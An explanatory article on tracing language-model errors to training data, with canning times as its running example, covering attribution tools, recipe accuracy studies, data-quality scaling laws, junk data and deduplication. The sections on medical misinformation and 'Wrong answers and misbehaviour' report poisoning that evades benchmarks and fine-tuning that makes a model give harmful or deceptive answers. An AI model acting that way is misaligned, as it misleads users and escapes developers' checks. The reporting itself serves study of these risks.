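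When the researchers asked models about "the famous meeting" between two people who could not have met, the wording almost certainly affected the answers. One such pair was Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. The researchers took 100 invented meetings from each of three models, searched for documents that mentioned both people, and found very few. The search would have counted any page that named both people, even if it didn't mention a meeting, so faulty text is an unlikely source for these stories. The false premise came from the prompt, as it does when a user asks how long to boil green beans.

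In the summarising task, the models were given the full text of a news story. Of 100 false statements in summaries by the better models, 83 garbled something in the story and 17 added something from outside it. The weakest model in this group, OLMo, added outside material more often. For each addition that could be traced, the researchers read ten relevant training documents and found no source. Neither cleaner training data nor a better search system would have corrected most of these summaries.

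The causes of wrong answers varied so much between tasks that a developer cannot assume errors about canning have the same causes as errors about senators or software. The developer has to trace a sample of the canning errors.

### Tracing an error step by step

Before changing anything, the developer should save the user's question, the standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the exact version of the model. Without the passages, nobody can tell whether the model copied an error from them or introduced it, as with Google's Christmas cake.

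The next step is to remove the retrieved passages and ask the question again several times. If the model stops giving the wrong time, the cause is either the passages or how the model used them, and reading the passages will usually show which. A passage may contain the wrong time, or the search system may have cut off the heading above the right one.

If the wrong time persists, the developer can paste the official table into the prompt. If the model still gives the wrong time, it is not following the table. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites research in which models judged a statement by whether it appeared in their pretraining data instead of by the text they had been given. A wrong time that is very common in that data could override a correct table in the same way.

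The developer should then reword the question and remove any false premise. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes a model that correctly named *Westlife* as the band Westlife's first album once, but named *Coast to Coast* another time. The model had the right answer in some form, so the error did not come from a missing fact. But when the answer is a round number, such as a canning time, one right answer in ten may be luck.

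If the model repeats the error when the question is reworded, the next step is to search a corpus for both the right and the wrong statement. The developer can search the real training data for OLMo, but has to use an open corpus as a substitute for a commercial model's data. Kandpal and colleagues found that the same facts are common or rare in nearly every web corpus, so the substitute gives a reasonable estimate of how widespread a canning time is, though it cannot show that a particular page was in the model's training data. The search should include variants such as "25 min" and "twenty-five minutes", along with the name of the food, because "25 minutes" alone will also return recipes for bread and lasagne.

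Finally, the developer compares the counts and reads the pages. In the earlier example, 60 pages gave the outdated 25 minutes and 40 gave the tested time. If 30 of the 60 quote the outdated time only to warn against it, then 40 pages recommend the tested time and only 30 recommend the old one. The warnings may still do some harm, because a model can pick up the number without the warning, as Google's system did with the article about glue. Some pages may also give 25 minutes correctly for a smaller jar, or be copies of one another.

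Sometimes the training data contains no correct answer. *Survey Results Toward Validating a Novel Low-Acid Seafood Recipe for Home Canning* (2025) reports that the official guidance has seven validated seafood recipes, for foods such as tuna, clams and king crab but not shrimp, lobster or blue crab. Any canning time for lobster in the training data is therefore untested, however many pages give it.

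| Result of the checks | Likely cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Error disappears without retrieval, and a passage contains it | Faulty page in the search collection | Remove or replace the page |
| Error disappears without retrieval, but the passages are right | Misread or badly split passage | Keep tables and headings together |
| Error disappears when the question is reworded | False premise or unclear wording | Have the assistant question the premise |
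| Error persists, and most relevant pages contain it | Shared error | Supply the tested time |
| Error persists, and hardly any page gives the right time | Rare fact | Supply the tested time |
| Nobody has tested the food | Missing knowledge | Have the assistant abstain |

### Tools for searching training text

Ravichander and colleagues searched with What's In My Big Data (WIMBD), a toolkit for examining widely used open corpora. They could find documents that mention two things together, such as a senator and a college, regardless of the words between them. This is useful for facts that can be phrased in many ways.

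Infini-gram finds exact phrases using an index of every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that begins there, so all copies of a phrase are next to each other. The program finds the first and last copies by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches, then counts the entries from first to last. Even for trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), each search takes only about 40 halvings.

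OLMoTrace, a tool from Ai2, uses infini-gram to search the training data for text that matches a finished answer (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). It first finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, stays within one sentence and is not part of a longer match. It keeps only the longest and most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents, then ranks the documents by how closely their words match the question and answer. The whole search covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including post-training data, and takes about 4.5 seconds.

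Many of the documents OLMoTrace shows are only loosely related to the answer. When GPT-4o rated their relevance from 0 to 3, the first document averaged 1.82 and the first five averaged 1.50. OLMoTrace also favours unusual wording, so it may well leave out a canning time such as "for 25 minutes", which consists of very common words. To count how often a particular time appears, a developer should search for it directly with infini-gram.

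Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after changing the names in it. OLMoTrace worked well on passages of seven tokens, because few of them contained a changed name. In passages longer than 15 tokens, the changes broke the match into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. Exact matching could similarly miss a recipe's source if the model wrote "string beans" where the source said "green beans".

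Influence functions use gradients to estimate how much a training document affected the probability of an answer, so they can in principle identify a document even when the model paraphrased it. Liu and colleagues consider the method to require too much computation for trillions of tokens, so tests of such methods tend to be much smaller. In one test, described in *TRAK* (2023), researchers further train a model on a known set of article abstracts and pick out the facts that it gets right only afterwards. They then know roughly where to look for the cause, instead of having to search the whole web.

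### Why a match does not prove a cause

Liu and colleagues warn that the documents OLMoTrace finds are neither proven causes of an answer nor evidence that the answer is correct. A wrong canning time may match a page in the corpus and still have come from somewhere else, such as another page, a false premise or a mixture of two correct recipes. To prove that the page caused the error, someone would have to show that the model answers differently without that page in its training data.

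It can be hard to tell whether a model calculated an answer or repeated it from its training data. Ai2's researchers found the sum 36 + 59 in their training data several times, along with its answer, 95, and suggested that a model may repeat it, the technology news site GeekWire reported. Anthropic had earlier traced the same answer in Claude to a complex internal process. The two findings are compatible, because they concern different models, and a model may be able to calculate a sum that was also in its training data. A more informative test would use many sums that don't appear in the training data, since a model that only repeated answers would get them wrong.

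Liu told GeekWire that some false documents had misled the model. Hanna Hajishirzi, his colleague at Ai2, was more cautious. She found the connection intuitive but said, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause". Her description is more accurate because the tool only compares wording.

Matches may also lie in an unimportant part of the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions. About 86 percent of the matching text was in the model's reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation, and only about 1 percent in its decision. Decisions are short, so a small share is unsurprising. But the same problem can arise with a canning answer, whose safety may depend on one number while nearly all the matching text is about washing jars.

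Failing to find a match is not conclusive either. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models can memorise false statements they produced themselves during post-training. A search of the pretraining corpus would miss these statements, and they may not be in any published dataset.

Comparing whole corpora has a similar problem. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on different corpora and found that the models did better on a test when their corpus used words in proportions closer to the test's. But the corpora also differed in genre and in how people had selected the pages, so the researchers treated the link as only an association until they had varied the selection within a single corpus. The equivalent experiment for one wrong canning time would be to retrain the model without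 the suspect pages, which is far too expensive for most developers.

### Tracing recipes to web pages

A study of recipes shows how easily a search for sources can seem to prove more than it does. In *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models*, Kvapil and Fajčík (2025) asked whether Mixtral, an open-weight model, invents its recipes or assembles them from existing ones. They chose 20 dishes, including coleslaw and Thai green curry, had the model write five recipes for each, and kept the one with the fewest obvious faults. They used three search engines to collect 18 web recipes per dish. Seven annotators spent 148 hours comparing Mixtral's recipes with these 360 web recipes.

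In 39 percent of comparisons, the annotators found Mixtral's ingredient on the page in the same form, and in another 30 percent in a slightly different form. Five pages combined covered nearly all the ingredients. Eight of the 247 ingredients, including black beans in chilli con carne and whole milk in chocolate mousse, had no exact match on any page.

Kvapil and Fajčík then repeated the searches for those eight with the missing ingredient's name added, and found a suitable recipe every time. They inferred that Mixtral uses an ingredient only if it was in the training data.

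That inference is much too strong. Anyone who searches for chilli with black beans will find it, whether or not a model has suggested it. The study needed a control, such as the same search for plausible ingredients that Mixtral had not used, or for the ingredients in a new recipe by a human cook. If those searches had succeeded as often, as seems likely, the original results would not be evidence of memorisation. The pages found may also not be in Mixtral's training data, which is not public. And because the researchers kept only the best of five recipes, they may have discarded the ones with the strangest ingredients, which would have been the best test of their claim.

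The results do support a more modest conclusion, that Mixtral's choice of ingredients was conventional. That fits Souza's experience with the AI cookie recipes.

Cooking steps were harder to match. The annotators found no equivalent in 36 percent of comparisons, and 29 steps, about 8 percent, never had an exact match. Twelve of the 29 came from the recipe for fettuccine Alfredo, in which Mixtral made the pasta from scratch while all 18 web recipes used ready-made pasta. Many cooks make their own pasta, so this gap probably reflects the choice of pages. Kvapil and Fajčík had not yet checked whether a wider search would account for the other 17. The annotators also agreed less often about steps (74 percent of the time) than about ingredients (85 percent).

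The annotations would not be much help with a canning recipe, because they covered ingredients, actions and tools but not quantities or times. A salsa recipe with a quarter of the necessary lemon juice would have matched a tested recipe on all three.

### How accurate are human-written recipes?

Several research groups have compared human-written recipes with official safety guidance. The groups did not sample training corpora, but they studied the kinds of sources that end up in them. The most common fault was missing information, which a search for false statements will not find.

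The safest way to tell whether meat is cooked is to measure its internal temperature, which for chicken should reach 165°F (74°C). NC State's *Cookbooks Give Readers (Mostly) Bad Advice On Food Safety* (2017) describes a review of 1,497 recipes in 29 bestselling cookbooks. Only 123 gave a temperature, and 89 of those were correct. Nearly all the recipes offered less reliable signs, such as cooking time or the colour of the meat. A similar study 25 years earlier had found much the same.

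Blogs were little better. Morrison and Young (2019), in *The Missing Ingredient: Food Safety Messages on Popular Recipe Blogs*, examined 479 recipes for meat, poultry or fish from 50 popular blogs. Seventy-nine included a temperature, which was correct in 48. Professional cooks were no more likely than amateurs to recommend a thermometer.

A model trained on these recipes would be more likely to leave out the thermometer and give only a time, such as "cook for 25 minutes", as most recipes do, than to give a wrong temperature. Most of the temperatures in the cookbooks were right, and pages without a temperature do not contradict them. *Recipes for Determining Doneness in Poultry Do Not Provide Appropriate Information* found that 95 percent of 474 poultry recipes gave a cooking time but only 33.7 percent recommended using a thermometer. It cites an experiment in which almost 30 percent of cooks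 who did not use a thermometer undercooked their chicken or turkey.

Accuracy varied widely by type of meat. In Morrison and Young's sample, 15 of the 16 temperatures for whole poultry were correct, but only 1 of the 11 for beef, veal and lamb was, perhaps because many cooks like these meats rarer than the government advises. A model trained on these blogs could therefore learn the right temperature for roast chicken and the wrong one for steak. An average accuracy for recipe blogs would hide this difference, so a developer has to check the sources food by food.

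*Content Analysis of Food Safety Information in Apple-Drying Recipes* (Low and Feng, 2024) found that university extension services did better than other sources, but not on every point. The drying temperature was missing from 41 percent of videos, 35 percent of cookbooks, 9 percent of extension publications and 8 percent of blogs. Most of the temperatures given were below 140°F (60°C), and some earlier studies had found that even 140°F did not reliably kill harmful bacteria on apples. Nobody had yet published tests of which combinations of thickness, time and temperature are safe for home drying, so even the extension services had no complete tested process to pass on.

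Popularity is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Achireko and Young (2026), in *Food Safety Information in Produce Washing and Cooking Doneness Videos on TikTok*, found that 76 of 100 videos contained information that conflicted with government guidance, and that videos saved by more users were more likely to conflict with it. Food professionals followed the guidance in 41.9 percent of their videos, compared with 15.9 percent for general creators, but most of the professionals' videos still conflicted with it.

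Canning advice has the same gaps, and the consequences can be worse. Of the 56 salsa recipes Savoie and Perry reviewed, 34 gave a correct processing time, but only 10 of those told the reader to start timing once the water was boiling. Only 8 blogs explained how to adjust for altitude, and 4 recipes were right on all three points. Much of the information the raters marked as incorrect was incomplete or came from outdated official guidance.

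Savoie and Perry also calculated that 91 percent of the recipes contained too little acid. This figure depends on their benchmark of 2.33 tablespoons of bottled lemon juice per cup of peppers and onions. One of the US Department of Agriculture's own tested salsas has only 1.9 tablespoons and would have failed. The problem is still real, because the blog recipes averaged 0.94 tablespoons and 21 percent did not have enough acid even for the tomatoes alone. Recipes that followed more of the other guidelines were no more likely to have enough acid, so a page with careful instructions about jars, lids and boiling water can still contain an unsafe recipe.

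*Evaluation and Impact of Food Safety Messages in New Media* (Brodt, 2020) studied YouTube videos and also measured the food. It looked at savoury jams, which contain ingredients such as onions or bacon and had no official tested recipe. Brodt scored 29 canning videos against general guidance, and they averaged 81 percent for ingredients but only 38 percent for processing steps. The low figure includes harmless omissions, such as not telling viewers to label the jars, so it does not mean that 62 percent of the videos were dangerous. The four expert videos scored higher than the amateur ones, but all four were about ordinary fruit jam, so the comparison is uneven.

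Three volunteers each made three onion jams by following amateur videos. Every jam had a pH below the botulism limit of 4.6. But their average dissolved solids, mostly sugar, ranged from 18 to 54 percent, while guidance for fruit jam calls for at least 65 percent. The jams also had more moisture available to microbes than the guidance allows, so they could spoil more easily. A developer who found these recipes in a corpus could not have learned these measurements from the text.

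## Estimating how much harm bad data does

To estimate how many more wrong answers to expect if a corpus contained twice as much faulty text, researchers train copies of the same model on data with different proportions of faulty text and compare the results. Tracing can show where one wrong answer came from, but it can't provide this estimate.

Studies of bad training data reach different estimates of harm depending on what they measure. Some measure prediction loss, the average penalty for failing to predict the next token. Others measure how many facts a model gets right, or how it behaves, such as whether it insults people or helps with a harmful request. Bad text that barely affects one measure may badly affect another, so a developer building a canning model can't infer the model's error rate from its loss curve.

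### A formula for data quality

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from what went into it. The best-known version uses only the size of the model and the amount of data. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a term for quality:

L = A/N^a + B/(D^b Q^g) + E

L is the prediction loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and Q the quality of the data, which is 1 for a clean corpus and lower for a worse one. The term with N is the loss from the model being too small, and the term with D and Q is the loss from having too little good data. E is the loss that would remain with an enormous model and unlimited clean text, because the next word isn't always predictable. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to measured losses.

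Since D and Q appear only in the product D^b Q^g, extra data can make up for poor quality. Halving Q divides the product by 2^g. To restore it, the developer has to multiply D by a factor k where k^b = 2^g, so k = 2^(g/b).

To estimate the exponents, Subramanyam and colleagues trained a language model with roughly 100 million parameters on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens from C4. They defined Q as the share of text samples left clean, and swapped half the tokens in each of the other samples for random ones. They tested seven levels of quality between 1 and 0.5 at each dataset size and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 63 runs. They did the same with a 133-million-parameter model that translated English into German, except that they blanked out tokens instead of swapping them.

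| Task | b | g | g/b | Data needed if Q halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting web text | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 | 2.02 times as much |
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 | 1.62 times as much |

For web text, a corpus that is half spoiled but twice as large has as many clean samples as the original, so the spoiled samples helped very little and did almost no damage. In translation, 1.62 times as much data contains only 81 percent as many clean samples, so the half-blank sentences must still have been of some use.

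In Subramanyam and colleagues' formula, the effective amount of data depends on g/b. For web text that ratio is 1.01, almost exactly what the simplest theory predicts. The loss rises slowly mainly because it responds slowly to any change in the amount of data, clean or not. Because g is well below 1, Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that models withstand corruption better than theory predicts, but the theory concerns the effective amount of data, which doesn't depend on g alone.

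The measured losses also suggest caution about larger corpora:

| Training tokens | Loss, all clean | Loss, half the samples spoiled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.95 | 0.13 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.67 | 0.09 |

At 10 billion tokens, the fitted formula gives a difference of only 0.05. By interpolation between the measured losses, 10 billion half-spoiled tokens did about as well as 4 billion clean ones, whereas the factor of 2.02 implies about 5 billion. The factor may therefore be too low for commercial corpora, which contain trillions of tokens. The experiments also used only one model size for each task, so they don't test whether cleaner data would let a developer use a smaller model.

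### Random noise and shared errors

Swapping tokens at random produces gibberish with no pattern to learn, whereas an outdated canning time appears in fluent sentences and is the same on every page that copied it. If a developer applied the formula to the earlier corpus of 60 outdated pages and 40 tested ones, counting Q as 0.4, the result would be to collect about two and a half times as much data. But adding pages in the same proportions would leave the model just as likely to give the outdated time.

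Prediction loss would not even reveal the problem, because test pages from the same web would contain the outdated time just as often.

A model can learn the truth even from data with many random errors. Subramanyam and colleagues cite classical results on learning from yes-or-no labels, which show that if a share r of the labels is flipped at random, D labels are worth about D × (1 − 2r)² clean ones. If 40 percent of the labels in a set of "safe" and "unsafe" recipes were wrong at random, each would be worth 0.04 of a clean label, so the developer would need 25 times as many as with clean labels. The right answers could still be recovered because most of the labels would be right, but at 50 percent the labels would carry no information.

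People who label recipes make systematic mistakes, though. Someone who believes that long boiling makes green beans safe will mislabel every recipe that relies on boiling them. The labels could be 90 percent correct overall but nearly all wrong for low-acid vegetables, and collecting more labels from the same people would reinforce the mistake.

### Junk text and stored facts

Prediction loss is an average over every token, so a few thousand lost facts hardly change it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated directly how much factual information a model had stored. They invented people, gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained GPT-2-style models of many sizes on their biographies. They then used the models' accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits the models must have stored. One bit is enough to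 choose between two equally likely options.

When the training data contained no junk, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. A few pages of canning tables would take up a negligible part of that capacity, so lack of room is unlikely to be why a model hasn't stored them.

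The researchers then made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk. The junk was biographies of 100 million other invented people, so many that most never appeared. Training lasted eight times as long, so each useful fact still appeared the same number of times. The table compares the useful information stored per parameter with the result for 100 appearances and no junk.

| Kind of junk | Appearances of each useful fact | Reduction in stored information |
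|---|---|---|
| Varied | 100 | Up to 20-fold |
| Varied | 300 | 3-fold |
| Varied | 600 | 1.5-fold |
| Varied | 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| Repetitive (only 1,000 people) | 100 | None |
| Varied, with a marker on useful text | 100 | 2-fold |
| Varied, with a marker on useful text | 300 | None |

None of the junk was false, and since it described other people, it never contradicted a useful biography. The damage plausibly occurred because each unfamiliar biography changed the model's parameters a little, and these changes gradually weakened its memory of facts that came up too rarely to be reinforced. Repetitive junk would do less damage because the model soon predicts it well, and its parameters then change little.

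For canning, this means that a thousand copies of one strawberry jam recipe may waste computing time without displacing much else. Many pages of unrelated detail, such as serial numbers (Allen-Zhu and Li's example), are more likely to crowd out a tested time that appears in only a few bulletins. A model should retain the time for green beans better because many pages give it.

The marker was a special token at the start of every useful biography. The model was given no explanation of the token, but in training it still learned to prioritise the text that followed. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph from Wikipedia, which any developer who trains a model from scratch could easily do. But a website's name would not separate useful text from junk perfectly, as their marker did. The experiment also doesn't show whether a marker would help when the blog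 and the extension service give different times for the same jar.

The loss of facts can be abrupt. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied models trained mostly on web text with a small share of fact-dense text. They found that learning from the fact-dense text did not always improve smoothly, and could jump once that text's share of the training data or the size of the model passed a threshold. A developer who tested canning tables on a small model might drop them because the model learned nothing from them, even though a larger model would have learned them well.

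### Small amounts of medical misinformation

In a 2025 experiment published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues used a far smaller amount of bad data and made it false on purpose. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing 0.001 percent of the training tokens with medical misinformation in that experiment led to 4.8 percent more harmful completions. The model's scores on standard medical benchmarks didn't change, so a developer who relied on them would not have noticed the problem.

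An increase of 4.8 percent is modest, but only one token in 100,000 was bad. The effect seems much less surprising when the bad text is compared only with other text on the same subject. In a hypothetical corpus of a billion pages, 0.001 percent is 10,000 pages, far more than the number of correct pages about a rarely canned vegetable. The share of bad text in a whole corpus is therefore a poor measure of the risk in one subject.

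Alber and colleagues also checked the model's outputs against a knowledge graph, a database of vetted relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. According to Artsi and colleagues, the check caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7 percent. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that were justified, so these figures imply that about one in five alarms was false.

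### Popular posts and skipped reasoning

Training text can also harm a model without teaching it anything false. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave four already trained models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, further training on posts from Twitter (now X). They defined junk in two ways. The first junk set contained short posts with more than 500 likes, replies and shares, and its control set contained long posts with none. The second contained posts that GPT-4o-mini judged sensational or superficial, and its control set contained posts the model rated as high quality. The researchers then briefly trained all the models on the same sample answers.

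The researchers also varied the proportion of junk for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, keeping the total at about 1.2 million tokens in the experiment with popular posts. The scores below are percentages. The science questions come from a school-level test on which the model should reason step by step. The other test requires the model to find and combine information in a long text.

| Share of junk | Science, popular junk | Long text, popular junk | Science, sensational junk |
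|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 |

Before any of this training, the model scored 77.2 on the science questions and 93.9 on the long texts. Popular junk did more harm as its share grew, but at 20 percent the effect was slight. Sensational junk affected the science score only when it made up the whole mixture. Even the long, unpopular control posts lowered both scores.

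That is a particular problem for the study's most quoted finding, that junk gives models "dark traits". On a personality test, the model's score for psychopathy rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on popular junk. But it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control posts, and to only 29.4 after training on equal parts of each. Scores this erratic are of little use for estimating how the effect depends on the amount of junk.

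The drop in reasoning is better supported. The model trained on popular junk gave 84 percent of its wrong answers without reasoning first. Training on short posts may simply have led it to write short answers. When GPT-4o-mini pointed out the faults and the model tried again, up to six times, it skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model had.

Further training repaired less of the damage. After training on 50,000 sample answers, which contained nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, the model's science score was still 17.3 points below the original. Xing and colleagues infer that the decline is deeply rooted. They may instead have used the wrong remedy, because the sample answers came from Alpaca, a dataset in which most answers are also brief.

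Training on popular posts harmed reasoning more than training on short ones. On the science questions, the gap between junk and control was 16.6 points when the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, and 10 points when they selected by length alone. Likes and shares therefore seem a poor reason to include a page in a corpus, as the TikTok videos on washing and cooking food also suggested. However, none of the tests measured whether the models had forgotten facts, and a canning assistant could reason less well but still reproduce the correct table.

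### Wrong answers and misbehaviour

Developers often adapt a model to one subject by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. Wrong answers in those examples can change how the model behaves far outside that subject. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They then asked it unrelated questions and counted the misaligned answers, meaning those that conflict with how its developers want it to behave, such as harmful or deceptive ones.

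The researchers varied how wrong the answers were rather than the number of wrong answers. A model wrote a wrong answer to each question, then rewrote it three times, making it worse each time. Another model rated the results, and the researchers sorted them into five groups. For example, when asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, one model answered Madrid in the mildest group and "floating in the Gulf of Mexico" in the most extreme.

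After fine-tuning on the mildest wrong answers in mathematics, the model gave misaligned answers to 4 percent of the unrelated questions. After fine-tuning on the most extreme wrong answers, that figure was more than 60 percent, and the model lost little general ability. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had given the wrong answers a lower probability. The researchers repeated the experiment on a smaller Qwen model and on Gemma-4-31B.

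The fine-tuned model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but on multiple-choice questions it still gave the right option a higher probability, so it seemed to have retained the correct information. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this conflict causes the misbehaviour.

They tested the idea on 12 recent news events, each with one false outcome. They had a model write two sets of training examples. For one set, they told it simply to assert the false outcome. For the other, they described a world in which the outcome was true, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. For 11 of the 12 events, the examples based on a coherent story led to less misalignment, and the fine-tuned models generally believed the false outcome more. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because the two sets also differed in wording. All the experiments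 used one efficient method of fine-tuning, so other methods may produce different results.

Faulty canning advice is mostly of the mild kind. A processing time of 25 minutes instead of 40 looks reasonable, so training on it would probably do little to a model's general behaviour. But because the error is plausible, the model can also learn it as fact more easily. A developer could therefore test the assistant's general behaviour and find nothing wrong, even though it had learned to recommend underprocessing beans.

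Accurate corrections could also do harm. When a laboratory revises a processing time, the new figure contradicts what the model has learned, just as a false one would. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues see this as a risk of updating a model by fine-tuning, although they did not test true facts that contradicted what the model had learned. Their results suggest that examples explaining why the time changed might be safer than examples that only state the new number.

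### When toxic text helped

Removing bad text does not always produce a better model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on the same 20 billion tokens of clean web text from C4. They varied the share of added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, from 0 to 25 percent of the total. Then they tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

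The table shows the average toxicity of the models' writing on one of the two tests, as rated by an automatic tool on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction applied | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on sample answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
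| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, as one would expect from "garbage in, garbage out". With any of the corrections it was less toxic, though for sample answers the difference was under 2 points. The most effective correction was steering, which means finding a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity the other way while the model writes.

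Li and colleagues think that a model trained on few examples of abuse represents it in a way that overlaps with other concepts, which makes it hard to suppress without disturbing them. They think more examples make the representation more distinct. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxic text slightly more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than from that of a clean model. Steered models were least toxic when trained with about 10 percent 4chan text, and became more toxic beyond that. Strong steering also worsened prediction, raising the 10 percent model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, a bigger increase than in the clean model.

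This is good evidence against deleting every unpleasant page by default, but adding wrong canning times to a corpus in the hope of a similar benefit would be a mistake. A model can learn to tell abuse from polite text because they usually look different, but a wrong canning time looks just like a right one. Pages that quote an old method and explain why it is unsafe are a closer equivalent to abusive text, and may well be worth keeping. Li and colleagues leave open whether their result extends beyond toxicity.

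### Training on machine-written text

As machine-written recipe sites and similar pages spread, later models will learn partly from the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can lead to "model collapse" over several generations. Early on, a model loses the rare parts of the original data. Later, its output becomes much less varied and barely resembles the original data.

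Chance alone can cause the early losses. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a rare vegetable, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 new pages. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them will mention the vegetable. If none do, a model trained only on those pages cannot recover the missing information. Each generation carries the same risk, so rare facts keep disappearing and common ones take their place.

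The researchers tested this on OPT-125m, a small model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write an artificial dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. They then measured each model's perplexity on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. When they also gave each new model a random 10 percent of the original data, performance got only slightly worse.

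These are effects on prediction loss, and the experiment gives little idea of what would happen to facts in a modern model. The first model in the chain, trained on real articles, already described a church as both 18th-century and late 19th-century. The experiment also used beam search to generate the text, which looks for highly probable continuations and may have sped up the loss of rare material.

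*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, a reply also published in 2024, questions the assumption that each generation's text replaces the last. It reports that collapse no longer occurs when machine-written text accumulates alongside the original data. Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly stay up when new ones appear. Developers can also keep copies of corpora from before chatbots. Shumailov and colleagues agree that access to the original data is crucial, and their own result with 10 percent of it supports this.

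Keeping the original data preserves its errors as well as its rare facts, and machine-written pages can still make a shared error more common. Suppose a model trained on the corpus with 60 outdated pages and 40 tested ones always gives the most likely answer. If people published 100 pages written by that model, all of them would contain the outdated time, raising its share of the corpus from 60 to 80 percent. Another 100 pages would raise it to 87 percent, even though all 40 tested pages would remain. If the model sampled its answers instead, the share would stay at about 60 percent. The experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* all used sampling, and the paper leaves the effect of generating text without randomness to future work.

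## Selecting and cleaning training data

Developers discard most web text before training a model, but the usual filters do not check whether a page is true. They are mainly meant to remove junk and raise benchmark scores. A well-written page with an outdated canning time from 1988 will pass nearly all of them, while a table of tested times may be removed.

### Extracting the text

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages running since 2007. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe building the FineWeb corpus from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They trained more than 70 small models to compare the options at each stage.

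| Stage | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| After removing adult sites, non-English pages and obvious junk | 36 trillion |
| After removing duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| After further rules about layout and wording | 15 trillion |
| After keeping only "educational" pages (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

Common Crawl supplies a text version of each page, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too many menus and standard notices. They trained a better model by extracting the text again from the original page code. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found the same for DCLM, the project described in *DataComp-LM*, where two extraction tools each raised the average score on 22 tasks by at least 2.5 points over Common Crawl's version. A developer interested in canning should also check how the tool handles tables, because a column of numbers is useless without its headings for jar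 size and altitude.

### Removing duplicates

The web is full of copied pages, many of them slightly altered. Penedo and colleagues used a method called MinHash to find them. It breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and passes every run through 112 functions that turn text into numbers. For each function, it keeps only the page's smallest number. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number for a given function equals their similarity *s*, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two pages together.

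The program then divides the 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight. It treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. For pages with similarity *s*, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 56 percent for a similarity of 0.7 and 92 percent for 0.8. The program keeps one page from each set of duplicates, chosen at random.

This can go wrong when a laboratory revises a canning time. A 300-word page has 296 runs of five words, and changing one number in the middle alters five of them. The old and new versions therefore share 291 of 301 distinct runs, a similarity of about 0.97, and the program will almost certainly treat them as duplicates. If both are in the same snapshot, perhaps because another site copied the old one, the revised time has only an even chance of being kept.

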